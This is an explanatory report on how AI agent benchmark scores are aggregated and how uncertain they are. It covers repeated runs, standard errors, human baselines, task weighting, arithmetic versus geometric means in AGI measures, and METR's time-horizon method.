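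Another way to summarise repeated runs is to take the median, which can hide occasional successes. In the earlier Accelerate Bench tests, Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times and reported the median result on each task. Hy3's total was 9.8% by this method, but the average of its three rounds was 11.8%. An agent that improves a program in only one run of three gets no credit for that task when the median is used.

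### Errors from runs, tasks and people

A total can be wrong because the agent had a lucky run, because the tasks happened to suit it, or because the human baseline is inaccurate. Running the agent more times on the same tasks reduces only the first error.

A model's results on the same task can vary widely between runs. Budanaz and colleagues ran two models 20 times each on four programs. On a text-search program, Qwen3.8-27B's speedups at the default setting ranged from 0.51 to almost 100, mainly because the model chose different methods. Five runs used a textbook algorithm and had a median speedup of 0.90, while the run with a speedup of 98 processed many characters at once on several processor cores. From this variation, Budanaz and colleagues estimate that one run on each of 40 tasks can reveal a speed difference only if it is at least about 1.3 to 2.0 times, depending on the model.

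Totals vary less than scores on single tasks because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. If the errors are independent, averaging over 32 tasks divides their typical size by √32, or about 5.7. Over three rounds of Accelerate Bench, the standard deviation of the total was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Astra's lead of 2.0 points over Hy4-Preview in the published table is smaller than either standard deviation. Some of the variation comes from the measurement itself. When Liu and colleagues scored the same finished programs again, the totals moved by about 1.5 points, and 10 of the 173 programs changed from correct to incorrect or vice versa.

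The error from the choice of tasks depends on what the total is supposed to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and m runs of each. Let B be the variance between the tasks' true success rates and W the average variance between runs of the same task. For similar tasks in general,

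standard error = √(B/n + W/(nm)),

where the standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. For the benchmark's own tasks, the term B/n disappears. The table assumes 100 tasks, an average success rate of 70%, B = 0.11 and W = 0.10.

| What the average describes | Error with 1 run per task | Error with 10 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
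| Similar tasks in general | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |

Increasing the number of runs on the same tasks from 100 to 1,000 cuts the error in the score for those tasks by two thirds, but cuts the error in estimating performance on similar tasks by only a quarter. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would reduce the second error to 1.4 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a particular benchmark without conclusive evidence that they differ on similar tasks.

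Whether it is better to repeat the same questions or add new ones also depends on the task. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. A group of models averaged about 83% on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were less consistent when answering the same logic question repeatedly, so repeated runs would help more there. Adding new questions would help more for the table task, because its questions differed more from one another.

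A standard error for similar tasks in general assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random, or at least representative, sample of those tasks. Designers rarely choose tasks at random. Liu and colleagues, for example, selected programs that would fit on one computer and could be checked automatically. The standard error does not account for the kinds of work that such a selection leaves out.

### Errors in the baseline

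A baseline has its own error, and squaring the efficiency ratio roughly doubles it. If a ratio is too high by a small fraction e, its square is too high by a factor of

(1 + e)² = 1 + 2e + e².

If a score is the square of the human baseline divided by the agent's action count, a baseline that is 10% too high makes the score 21% too high. The error can be much larger when only a few people set the baseline. Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 9, 12, 16 and 30 actions, and an agent takes 24. The median of 12 gives a score of 0.25. A slightly different group might easily have had a median of 9 or 16, which would give 0.14 or 0.44. ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar formula, and some of its levels have baselines from only two or three people.

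This error affects every agent's score. If the baseline is too high by the same percentage on every task, the ranking stays the same as long as no score reaches a cap. But all the agents look closer to human performance than they are, and running them again wouldn't reveal the error. If the errors differ between tasks, they act like unintended weights and can change the ranking.

Baselines made of programs have errors too. Budanaz and colleagues cite an audit that reran the expert improvements behind two similar benchmarks, GSO and SWE-Perf. The expert's speedup remained reliably detectable on only 39 of 102 GSO tasks and 11 of 140 SWE-Perf tasks. A measure such as "95% of the expert's speedup" means little on tasks where that speedup can't be reliably detected.

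A floor on the score can turn random timing errors into an upward bias. Accelerate Bench gives zero to a program that is slower than the original, so timing errors can push a score above zero but not below it. Liu and colleagues submitted all 32 original programs unchanged and got a score of 0.40% instead of 0. In older timing records, raising every baseline time by 1% would have newly credited 50 of 625 correct programs with an improvement. The changes in score are tiny, but they could matter on a benchmark where most agents score near zero.

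### Intervals for the difference between agents

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the choice of tasks. To compare two agents on Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues draw 32 tasks at random from the original 32, allowing the same task to appear several times or not at all. They calculate the difference between the agents' average scores on the drawn tasks and repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

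The comparison is paired because each draw uses the same tasks for both agents. Pairing removes much of the variation, since a hard task usually lowers both scores. If each agent's task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and the correlation between the two agents is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points with pairing and 7.5 if the calculation ignores it. Two agents can therefore differ clearly even when their separate error bars overlap.

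| Comparison | Difference in runtime saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 − Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.0 points | 0.0 to 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 − GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.2 points | 0.1 to 18.2 |

Both intervals end almost exactly at zero, so the evidence for the top three places is borderline. Sonnet's 8.0-point lead also depends heavily on how the stopped runs are treated, since giving Opus the stand-in results would reduce it by 5.8 points. Sonnet's lead over every agent from other companies is much clearer, with the lower end of each interval at 13.4 points or more. Below the two Claude models, no agent is clearly ahead of the one ranked just after it. The intervals separate 64 of the 120 possible pairs of agents.

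These intervals still don't account for the variation between runs or the number of comparisons. If all 16 agents were equally good, about 6 of the 120 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Budanaz and colleagues correct for this when they test many changes to an agent.

An interval that includes no difference doesn't show that two agents are equal. In the eight-task example, the speed ratio of 1.22 has an interval from 0.71 to 2.00, so the change might have slowed the agent considerably or doubled its speed. Budanaz and colleagues accept two set-ups as equivalent only if the data rule out a speed difference of more than a factor of 1.2. Of their 48 comparisons, 6 showed a difference in speed, 5 showed equivalence and 37 were inconclusive.

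NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 that covers both language models and agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against treating scores as absolute. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when choosing the number of tasks and runs, and says human baselines should be statistically robust. It formally excludes agent evaluations but notes that its advice applies to many of them.

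Cost is the main obstacle to repeating runs. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which builds harder tasks for agents, reports pass^1 and pass^3 without error bars because further runs were too expensive. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each, so repeating a test of a few hundred tasks would have been affordable. But GPT-6 Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, so five such tests would cost about $94,000. Paired bootstrap intervals require no extra runs, so they can be published even for expensive benchmarks.

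A fixed margin takes even less work to apply. SMT-COMP, a contest for solvers of logical formulas, lets a modified version of an existing solver win a division only if it improves the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. This stops trivial changes from winning, but 10% may be too small a margin when there are few problems and needlessly strict when there are thousands.

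## How much each task and group of tasks counts

An agent's lead may depend on how much each task counts, even when a paired interval shows that the lead is unlikely to be luck. Suppose a benchmark has 90 programming tasks and 10 research tasks, and two agents have different strengths.

| | Agent Q | Agent R | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (90 tasks) | 60% | 50% | Q |
| Research (10 tasks) | 10% | 60% | R |
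| Average over tasks | 55% | 51% | Q |
| Average over groups | 35% | 55% | R |

The average over tasks counts every task equally, so Q's total is (54 + 1)/100. The average over groups takes each group's score first and then averages the two, which gives Q (60% + 10%)/2. If there are G groups, and group g has n_g tasks and an average score of S_g, then

- average over tasks = (n₁·S₁ + … + n_G·S_G)/(n₁ + … + n_G)
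- average over groups = (S₁ + … + S_G)/G.

Averaging the group scores makes each research task count nine times as much as each programming task. R scores higher than Q overall when the research group has more than a sixth of the total weight. If R had led in both groups, it would have ranked above Q under any weights.

The average over tasks is the better forecast if the mix of tasks matches the mix of work an agent will do. But designers may have included 90 programming tasks only because such tasks are easy to collect, and then the average over groups makes more sense. It is also less precise, since half of the total rests on ten tasks. A common measure of this loss, for weights that add up to 1, is

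effective number of tasks = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

With equal weights, this is n. In the example, averaging over groups reduces it from 100 to 36. If all the tasks are equally variable, chance then affects the total as much as it would on a benchmark of 36 equally weighted tasks.

### Both averages in use

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) has four groups of tasks, covering code, web pages, office work and security. Its designers publish a score for each group but no overall average, because each group is scored differently. Code tasks, for example, use hidden tests, while web tasks start at 1 and lose points for each failed check. Some users of the benchmark calculate an average anyway. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) averaged over all 260 tasks when they tested a way to shorten the history an agent carries, in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*. The model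 DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69.9 without their method and 71.6 with the better version of it. Giving the four groups equal weight would give almost the same scores, 69.7 and 71.4, because the groups are similar in size (80, 70, 60 and 50 tasks).

The choice of weights matters more in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which describes a way to train agents on computer-generated screenshots. Its overall score weights four existing benchmarks equally, although the largest has 2.5 times as many tasks as the smallest.

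| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 361 | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| macOSWorld | 231 | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 154 | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 143 | 14.0% | 32.2% |
| Average over benchmarks | | 23.6% | 36.5% |
| Average over tasks | | 26.3% | 38.3% |

The gain is 12.8 points when averaged over benchmarks and 12.0 when averaged over tasks. Weighting the benchmarks equally raises the gain because the smallest benchmark improved most, and it lowers the overall scores before and after training because the largest benchmark had the highest score before training. Equal weights are reasonable here because different teams built the four benchmarks, and nothing suggests that their sizes reflect how common each kind of work is.

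### Weighting by money

Some designers give tasks unequal weights on purpose, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its levels. One possible basis is money. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of over 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork, a website for freelancers, with total payouts of $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). If v is a job's price and s is 1 for a completed job and 0 for any other, then

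share of the money earned = (v₁·s₁ + … + vₙ·sₙ)/(v₁ + … + vₙ).

The share of money earned can differ greatly from the share of jobs completed. Suppose nine jobs pay $100 each and a tenth pays $2,100. An agent that completes only the nine small jobs finishes 90% of the jobs but earns 30% of the money, while one that completes only the large job earns 70%. The effective number of tasks is only 2, so one lucky run on the large job could decide the ranking.

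The price a client paid for a task is good evidence of what the work was worth to that client, so it is useful for predicting economic effects. But prices also depend on urgency, bargaining and local wages, which have little to do with an agent's skill. An estimated price is even weaker evidence because no client paid it. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* introduces a benchmark of over 1,100 tasks with an estimated average price of $306, so the benchmark's weights depend on a guess about the market.

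An index can also weight whole groups of tasks by their economic value. The Vals AI Index weights finance, law and a third sector by their contributions to US output, according to Vyas, who combines several such indexes into one. Finance contributes about $2 trillion and law about $360 billion, so finance counts more than five times as much as law, which makes the overall score more useful to an investor than to a law firm.

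### Weighting by expert judgement

*PaperBench*, the test of replicating machine-learning papers, relies on experts. For each of its 20 papers, the designers worked with one of the original authors to break the replication into a tree of requirements. The main results form the large branches, and each branch divides until it reaches requirements that a grader can simply pass or fail. The designers also gave each item a weight for its importance relative to the other items on the same branch. An item with m parts scores

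(w₁·s₁ + … + w_m·s_m)/(w₁ + … + w_m),

where s is the score of each part. The calculation starts at the smallest requirements and works up to a single score for the paper. The benchmark's total is the plain average over the 20 papers.

The weight of a small requirement is therefore the product of the shares along its path through the tree. Suppose a paper has a "code" branch with a weight of 1 and ten requirements, and a "results" branch with a weight of 3 and three requirements. If the requirements within each branch have equal weights, each code requirement determines 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%, of the paper's score, and each results requirement determines 3/4 × 1/3, or 25%. An agent that writes all the code correctly but reproduces no results meets 10 of the 13 requirements and scores 25%.

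The tree also keeps papers with longer rubrics from counting more. The rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 entries, but each paper counts for 5% of the total. If every entry counted equally, the paper with the longest rubric would count for 23%.

Authors are well placed to judge which of their results matter, but other experts might weight them differently, and the choice of weights can greatly affect scores. PaperBench grades whether the code looks correct, whether it runs and whether the results match the paper. A cheaper version grades only the first, in effect giving the other two no weight. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

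### Weighting by coverage

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is meant to cover a range of abilities evenly. The current version, 5.0.1, gives 25% of the total weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and divides each quarter among two or three tests. The weights in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The last column shows how much each test would count if every item had the same weight.

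| Test | Category | Items | Weight | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 91 | 15% | 1.8% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 5% | 12.7% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5% | 1.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 15% | 2.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 70 | 15% | 1.4% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Science | 40 | 10% | 0.8% |
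| AA-Omniscience | General | 3,000 | 15% | 58.2% |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 10% | 19.4% |

If every item counted equally, short questions would make up most of the average, because they take much less work to write than long projects and so are more numerous. The index avoids this by counting one CritPt physics problem 50 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question.

The rescaling of a test also acts as a weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons between models' work. The index converts it to

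(rating − 500)/2,000, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points to the index, although the test's official weight would still be 15%.

Weighting groups equally makes sense only if the groups themselves do. In an index with four equally weighted categories, for example, splitting coding into two categories would raise its share from 25% to 40%. Artificial Analysis has changed its weights several times in 2026. Its four categories began the year at 25% each. In June the company raised the agents category to 34% and cut general ability to 18%, describing the change as a shift toward agentic work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October it returned to 25% each, with a different set of tests. No measurement can show whether 25%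 or 34% is the right weight for agents, so a close ranking is worth checking under both.

### Weights in effect

Near-duplicate tasks give one skill extra weight, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that test ten different skills, and the designer adds nine slight variations of the first. That skill's share of the overall score rises from 10% to 10/19, or 53%. The score of an agent that lacks only this skill falls from 90% to 47%. The error bars also become too narrow if the calculation treats the 19 tasks as independent. One remedy is to average the scores on all ten versions and count them as one task. In its measurements, METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of related tasks, but the family still counts for more than a single task.

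Overlap can also occur inside a task or between categories. One coding task in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* has about a dozen checks on the fields of a program's interface. An agent that leaves out one field can fail several of them and lose a large part of the score. The Artificial Analysis index counts Terminal-Bench 4.0 as coding and Terminal-Bench-Science as science, but in both, the agent works by typing commands into a terminal. A model that handles terminals badly may lose points on both tests, which together make up 25% of the index.

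Tasks that every agent passes, or every agent fails, have the opposite effect. If two agents score a and b on each task, the difference between their totals is

w₁·(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ·(aₙ − bₙ),

and a task with equal scores adds nothing to it. Suppose a benchmark has 50 coding and 50 office tasks, all the agents pass 40 of the office tasks, and they all fail 10 of the coding tasks. The ranking then depends on 40 coding tasks and 10 office tasks. Coding officially counts for half the total but supplies 80% of the tasks that can separate the agents.

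The same thing happens to a lesser extent when scores are close together. In the CodeBuddy Code harness, the seven models on *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* differ by at most 4.9 points on office tasks but by up to 20.9 on web tasks, so web tasks would influence an equal-weight average ranking far more than office tasks. That average would also put GLM-5.2 first with 73.7, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.3. Opus scores higher in three of the four groups, but GLM's 12-point lead on security outweighs Opus's leads in the other three. If the differences in security scores had been half as large, Opus would have come first. This supports the designers' decision not to publish an overall average.

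Removing a task that every model passes leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers every total. Artificial Analysis dropped the IFBench test from its index in June because it no longer separated the leading models. It had also replaced three tests in January. VentureBeat reported that the top scores then fell from 73 to 50 or below, although the models had not become worse. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who lists the index beside descriptions of how models are built, keeps scores from different versions in separate fields.

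Tasks that every agent fails are worth keeping unless they are impossible, since they may distinguish between later agents. An audit of ScienceBoard found faults in 13 of its 26 tasks on formal proofs, and nine of the 13 asked for a proof of a false statement. *AutoGUIWorld* leaves out all 26, which removes the faulty tasks but also reduces the weight of formal proof to zero. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* checks for such faults in advance, accepting a task only if a reference solution earns full marks and an untouched workspace earns no more than 0.3.

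### Whether strength can offset weakness

Any weighted arithmetic mean lets an agent make up for failure in one area with success in another. Index designers have long had to decide whether to allow this. The Human Development Index, for example, combines measures of health, education and income. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with the geometric mean, so that a high result in one could no longer fully offset a low result in another. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher arithmetic mean than a country with 0.68 on all three (0.70 compared with 0.68), but a lower geometric mean (0.62 compared with 0.68).

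The same dispute arose in 2025 over how to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and give each one 10% of the total, to reward breadth. The table shows the points they gave two OpenAI models, out of 10 for each ability.

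| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories still earns 9 points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. Different weights would not remove the problem, because a system that cannot store memories could still score 70% if memory storage counted for 30%. A geometric mean would give that system a score of zero at any weight above zero.

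Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the mean instead. The proposal averages the power means M_p over the whole range from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean:

score = ½ × the integral of M_p from p = −1 to p = 1.

Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point higher than in the table above.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
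| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's score falls from more than halfway to AGI to less than a quarter of the way. But it is now more than three times GPT-4's score instead of about twice, because GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has only one.

Fourati argues that a mind needs all its main faculties, since reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. People who do well on one ability also tend to do well on the others. This is better evidence about people than about machines, because GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so at least some abilities can develop without others. Fourati also points out that the 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that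 GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard test. That is weak support, because a percentage on one difficult test is not on the same scale as a percentage of human ability.

The results also depend on the arbitrary value used to replace each zero. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, but Fourati gets 16% by substituting a tiny positive value. A value ten thousand times larger, which would still be 1% or less, would raise the 16% to about 40%. If GPT-5's actual score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points and the geometric mean by nearly 40. A model with nine perfect scores and one zero would get 90% from the arithmetic mean and just under 40% from Fourati's average.

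The arithmetic mean makes it easy for anyone to see where the points came from, and it limits how much a zero from a crude test can lower the overall score. Both methods give 100% only to a system with full marks on everything, so they define AGI the same way and differ only in how far from it they place a system.

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean depends on whether the work needs the abilities together. An arithmetic mean suits a company that can send coding to one model and documents to another, because each model's weaknesses matter little. Category scores should preferably appear beside the total. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index and category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which are far more useful than the total for choosing a model for science. A geometric mean better suits a single job that needs planning,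 memory and vision at every stage, because strong planning can't make up for misreading the screen. This holds only if no score is zero merely because the test was too hard.

Designers can also prevent successes from offsetting failures within a task but allow it between tasks. AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on business software, gives credit for the share of a task's objectives that the agent completes, but gives none if the agent breaks something it should have left alone. The web tasks of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* subtract 0.1 to 0.3 from the score for an ordinary failed check and give a score of zero for a fatal one. Such rules suit failures that do damage, because completed objectives are of little use to a customer if the agent has also corrupted the customer's records.

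## Using human completion time as a scale of difficulty

An agent's average score rises when designers add easy tasks, even if the agent stays the same. An alternative is to place the tasks on a scale of difficulty, fit a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as difficulty rises, and report one point on that curve. METR uses human completion time as its scale. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

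Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It averages 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If the ratio of 15-minute to one-hour to four-hour tasks is 8:1:1 instead, the average rises to 71%, but the 50% time horizon is still one hour.

Here the human's time measures only the difficulty of the task, whereas an efficiency ratio compares it with the agent's time. The agent's speed does not affect its score, so an agent that takes five minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours gets the same credit as one that takes three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

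### From human times to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for these instead. A long task must also be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

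Agents attempt each task several times, and every run passes or fails. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) describes the curve that it fits to these results. If t is the task's human time, h the agent's 50% horizon and b the slope, then

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(b · log₂(t/h))).

The fit finds the values of h and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from eight hours to sixteen. The table shows the effect of the slope.

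| Human time of the task | Success rate with a slope of 0.7 | Success rate with a slope of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 80% | 62% |
| Half the horizon | 67% | 56% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 33% | 44% |
| Four times the horizon | 20% | 38% |

With a slope of 0.7, each doubling of the task's length roughly halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at the horizon, about 1 to 2 at twice that length and about 1 to 4 at four times that length.

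METR also reports the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/b).

With a slope of 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A 99% horizon would be about 1/95 of the 50% horizon, or under 8 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

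The 50% and 80% horizons can rank agents differently. Suppose agent N has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1.4, while agent P has a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.5. P ranks higher at 50%, but N ranks higher at 80%, with a horizon of an hour compared with 26 minutes for P.

METR gives related tasks less weight. It groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%. It computes the confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks, then runs.

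### When agents pass almost every task

An agent that passes every task has an average of 100% but no measurable horizon, because any horizon far above the longest task fits the results, and a longer one always fits slightly better. Even when the agent fails a few of the longest tasks, small changes in its results can greatly change the estimate. Suppose those tasks take 16 hours and the slope is 0.7. If the agent succeeds in 36 of 40 runs on them (90%), the implied 50% horizon is 141 hours. Two more successes (95%) would raise it to 295 hours.

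METR's estimates reached this range in 2026. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for them are more often guesses.

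In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. It listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore one of the last that the suite could support, and even for that estimate, the upper end of the interval is 12 times the lower end.

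Statistical details also matter more near the top of the scale. Until March, METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR has responded to saturation with harder tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks let the suite measure more capable agents, but timing people on them is expensive, so their lengths are more likely to be estimates.

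### The comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Many of them publish only a total score for each model. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon at which the predicted total matched the published one. On METR's own suite, this shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

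| Domain | 50% horizon of leading models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use by mouse, keyboard or web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |

The time horizons in the table are long out of date, but they still show how much a model's ability can vary between domains. A model that could handle programming problems that take a person an hour could fail at tasks that take a person a minute using a graphical interface.

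METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, the 80% horizon is 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the result depends heavily on which success rate is chosen. This rule excluded Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not a useful measure of the model's ability. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a question takes a person, who can skip through a long video to find the answer.

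Price was no better as a scale of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what a job paid. METR advises against calculating a horizon in dollars for this benchmark and prefers the share of money earned or a plain average.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Because of the exclusion rule, which prevents meaningless numbers, that finding covers only domains with a usable measure of task length. METR also notes that benchmarks tend to cover work that AI does relatively well.

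### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

On METR's own tasks, human time predicts success well overall, but not equally well for tasks of all lengths. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models, replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that difficulty barely rises with human time in that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

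Nguyen and Fithian found that the flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so using the curve changes the early part of the trend more than the recent part. But nobody knows how the curve continues for tasks that take people more than a day, and another flat stretch there would make rapid growth in the horizon less impressive than it looked.

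Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon thus describes success across a group of tasks, and the chance of success on many individual tasks of that length is close to 0% or 100%.

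### One slope or many

METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each agent, so an agent's horizon can fall when its results improve. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed some of them. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

A handful of failures on trivial tasks can increase the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A steep curve gives such failures a very low probability, so the fit becomes flatter. The flatter curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it, and so it crosses 50% later. Because this measure can fall when an agent does better, it is a poor basis for ranking agents that are close together.

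Giving all agents the same slope removes this problem. Among the methods METR compared, a shared slope also best predicted results on unseen task families. It would put Opus 4.6's time horizon at just over 8 hours. METR calls the alternatives reasonable and notes that their estimates mostly stay within the published intervals. This is true, but partly because those intervals are so wide.

A shared slope has another consequence. For each agent, the best-fitting horizon satisfies

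sum over tasks of weight × (observed success rate − fitted success rate) = 0,

so the agent's weighted average success rate equals the average that the curve predicts. A longer horizon raises every predicted rate. Agents tested on the same tasks therefore rank in exactly the same order by horizon as by weighted average. The horizon then contributes a unit that people can understand, but no new information about which agent is better.

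The shape of the curve is also uncertain. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute that a task takes a human, it would succeed on 25% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 6% of tasks four times as long. The logistic curve gives 33% and 20%. METR tried a more general curve that includes the constant-risk case, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the standard logistic curve.

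### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without successful attempts fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest listed task lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. METR calculates that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

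Using only successful attempts can instead lower the estimate of a task's length. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and three others give up after eight hours each. METR's method gives a length of two hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. An employer who tried such people at random until one succeeded would average 1.5 failures first. Adding the mean successful time of 2.5 hours, the expected total would be 1.5 × 8 + 2.5, or 14.5 hours.

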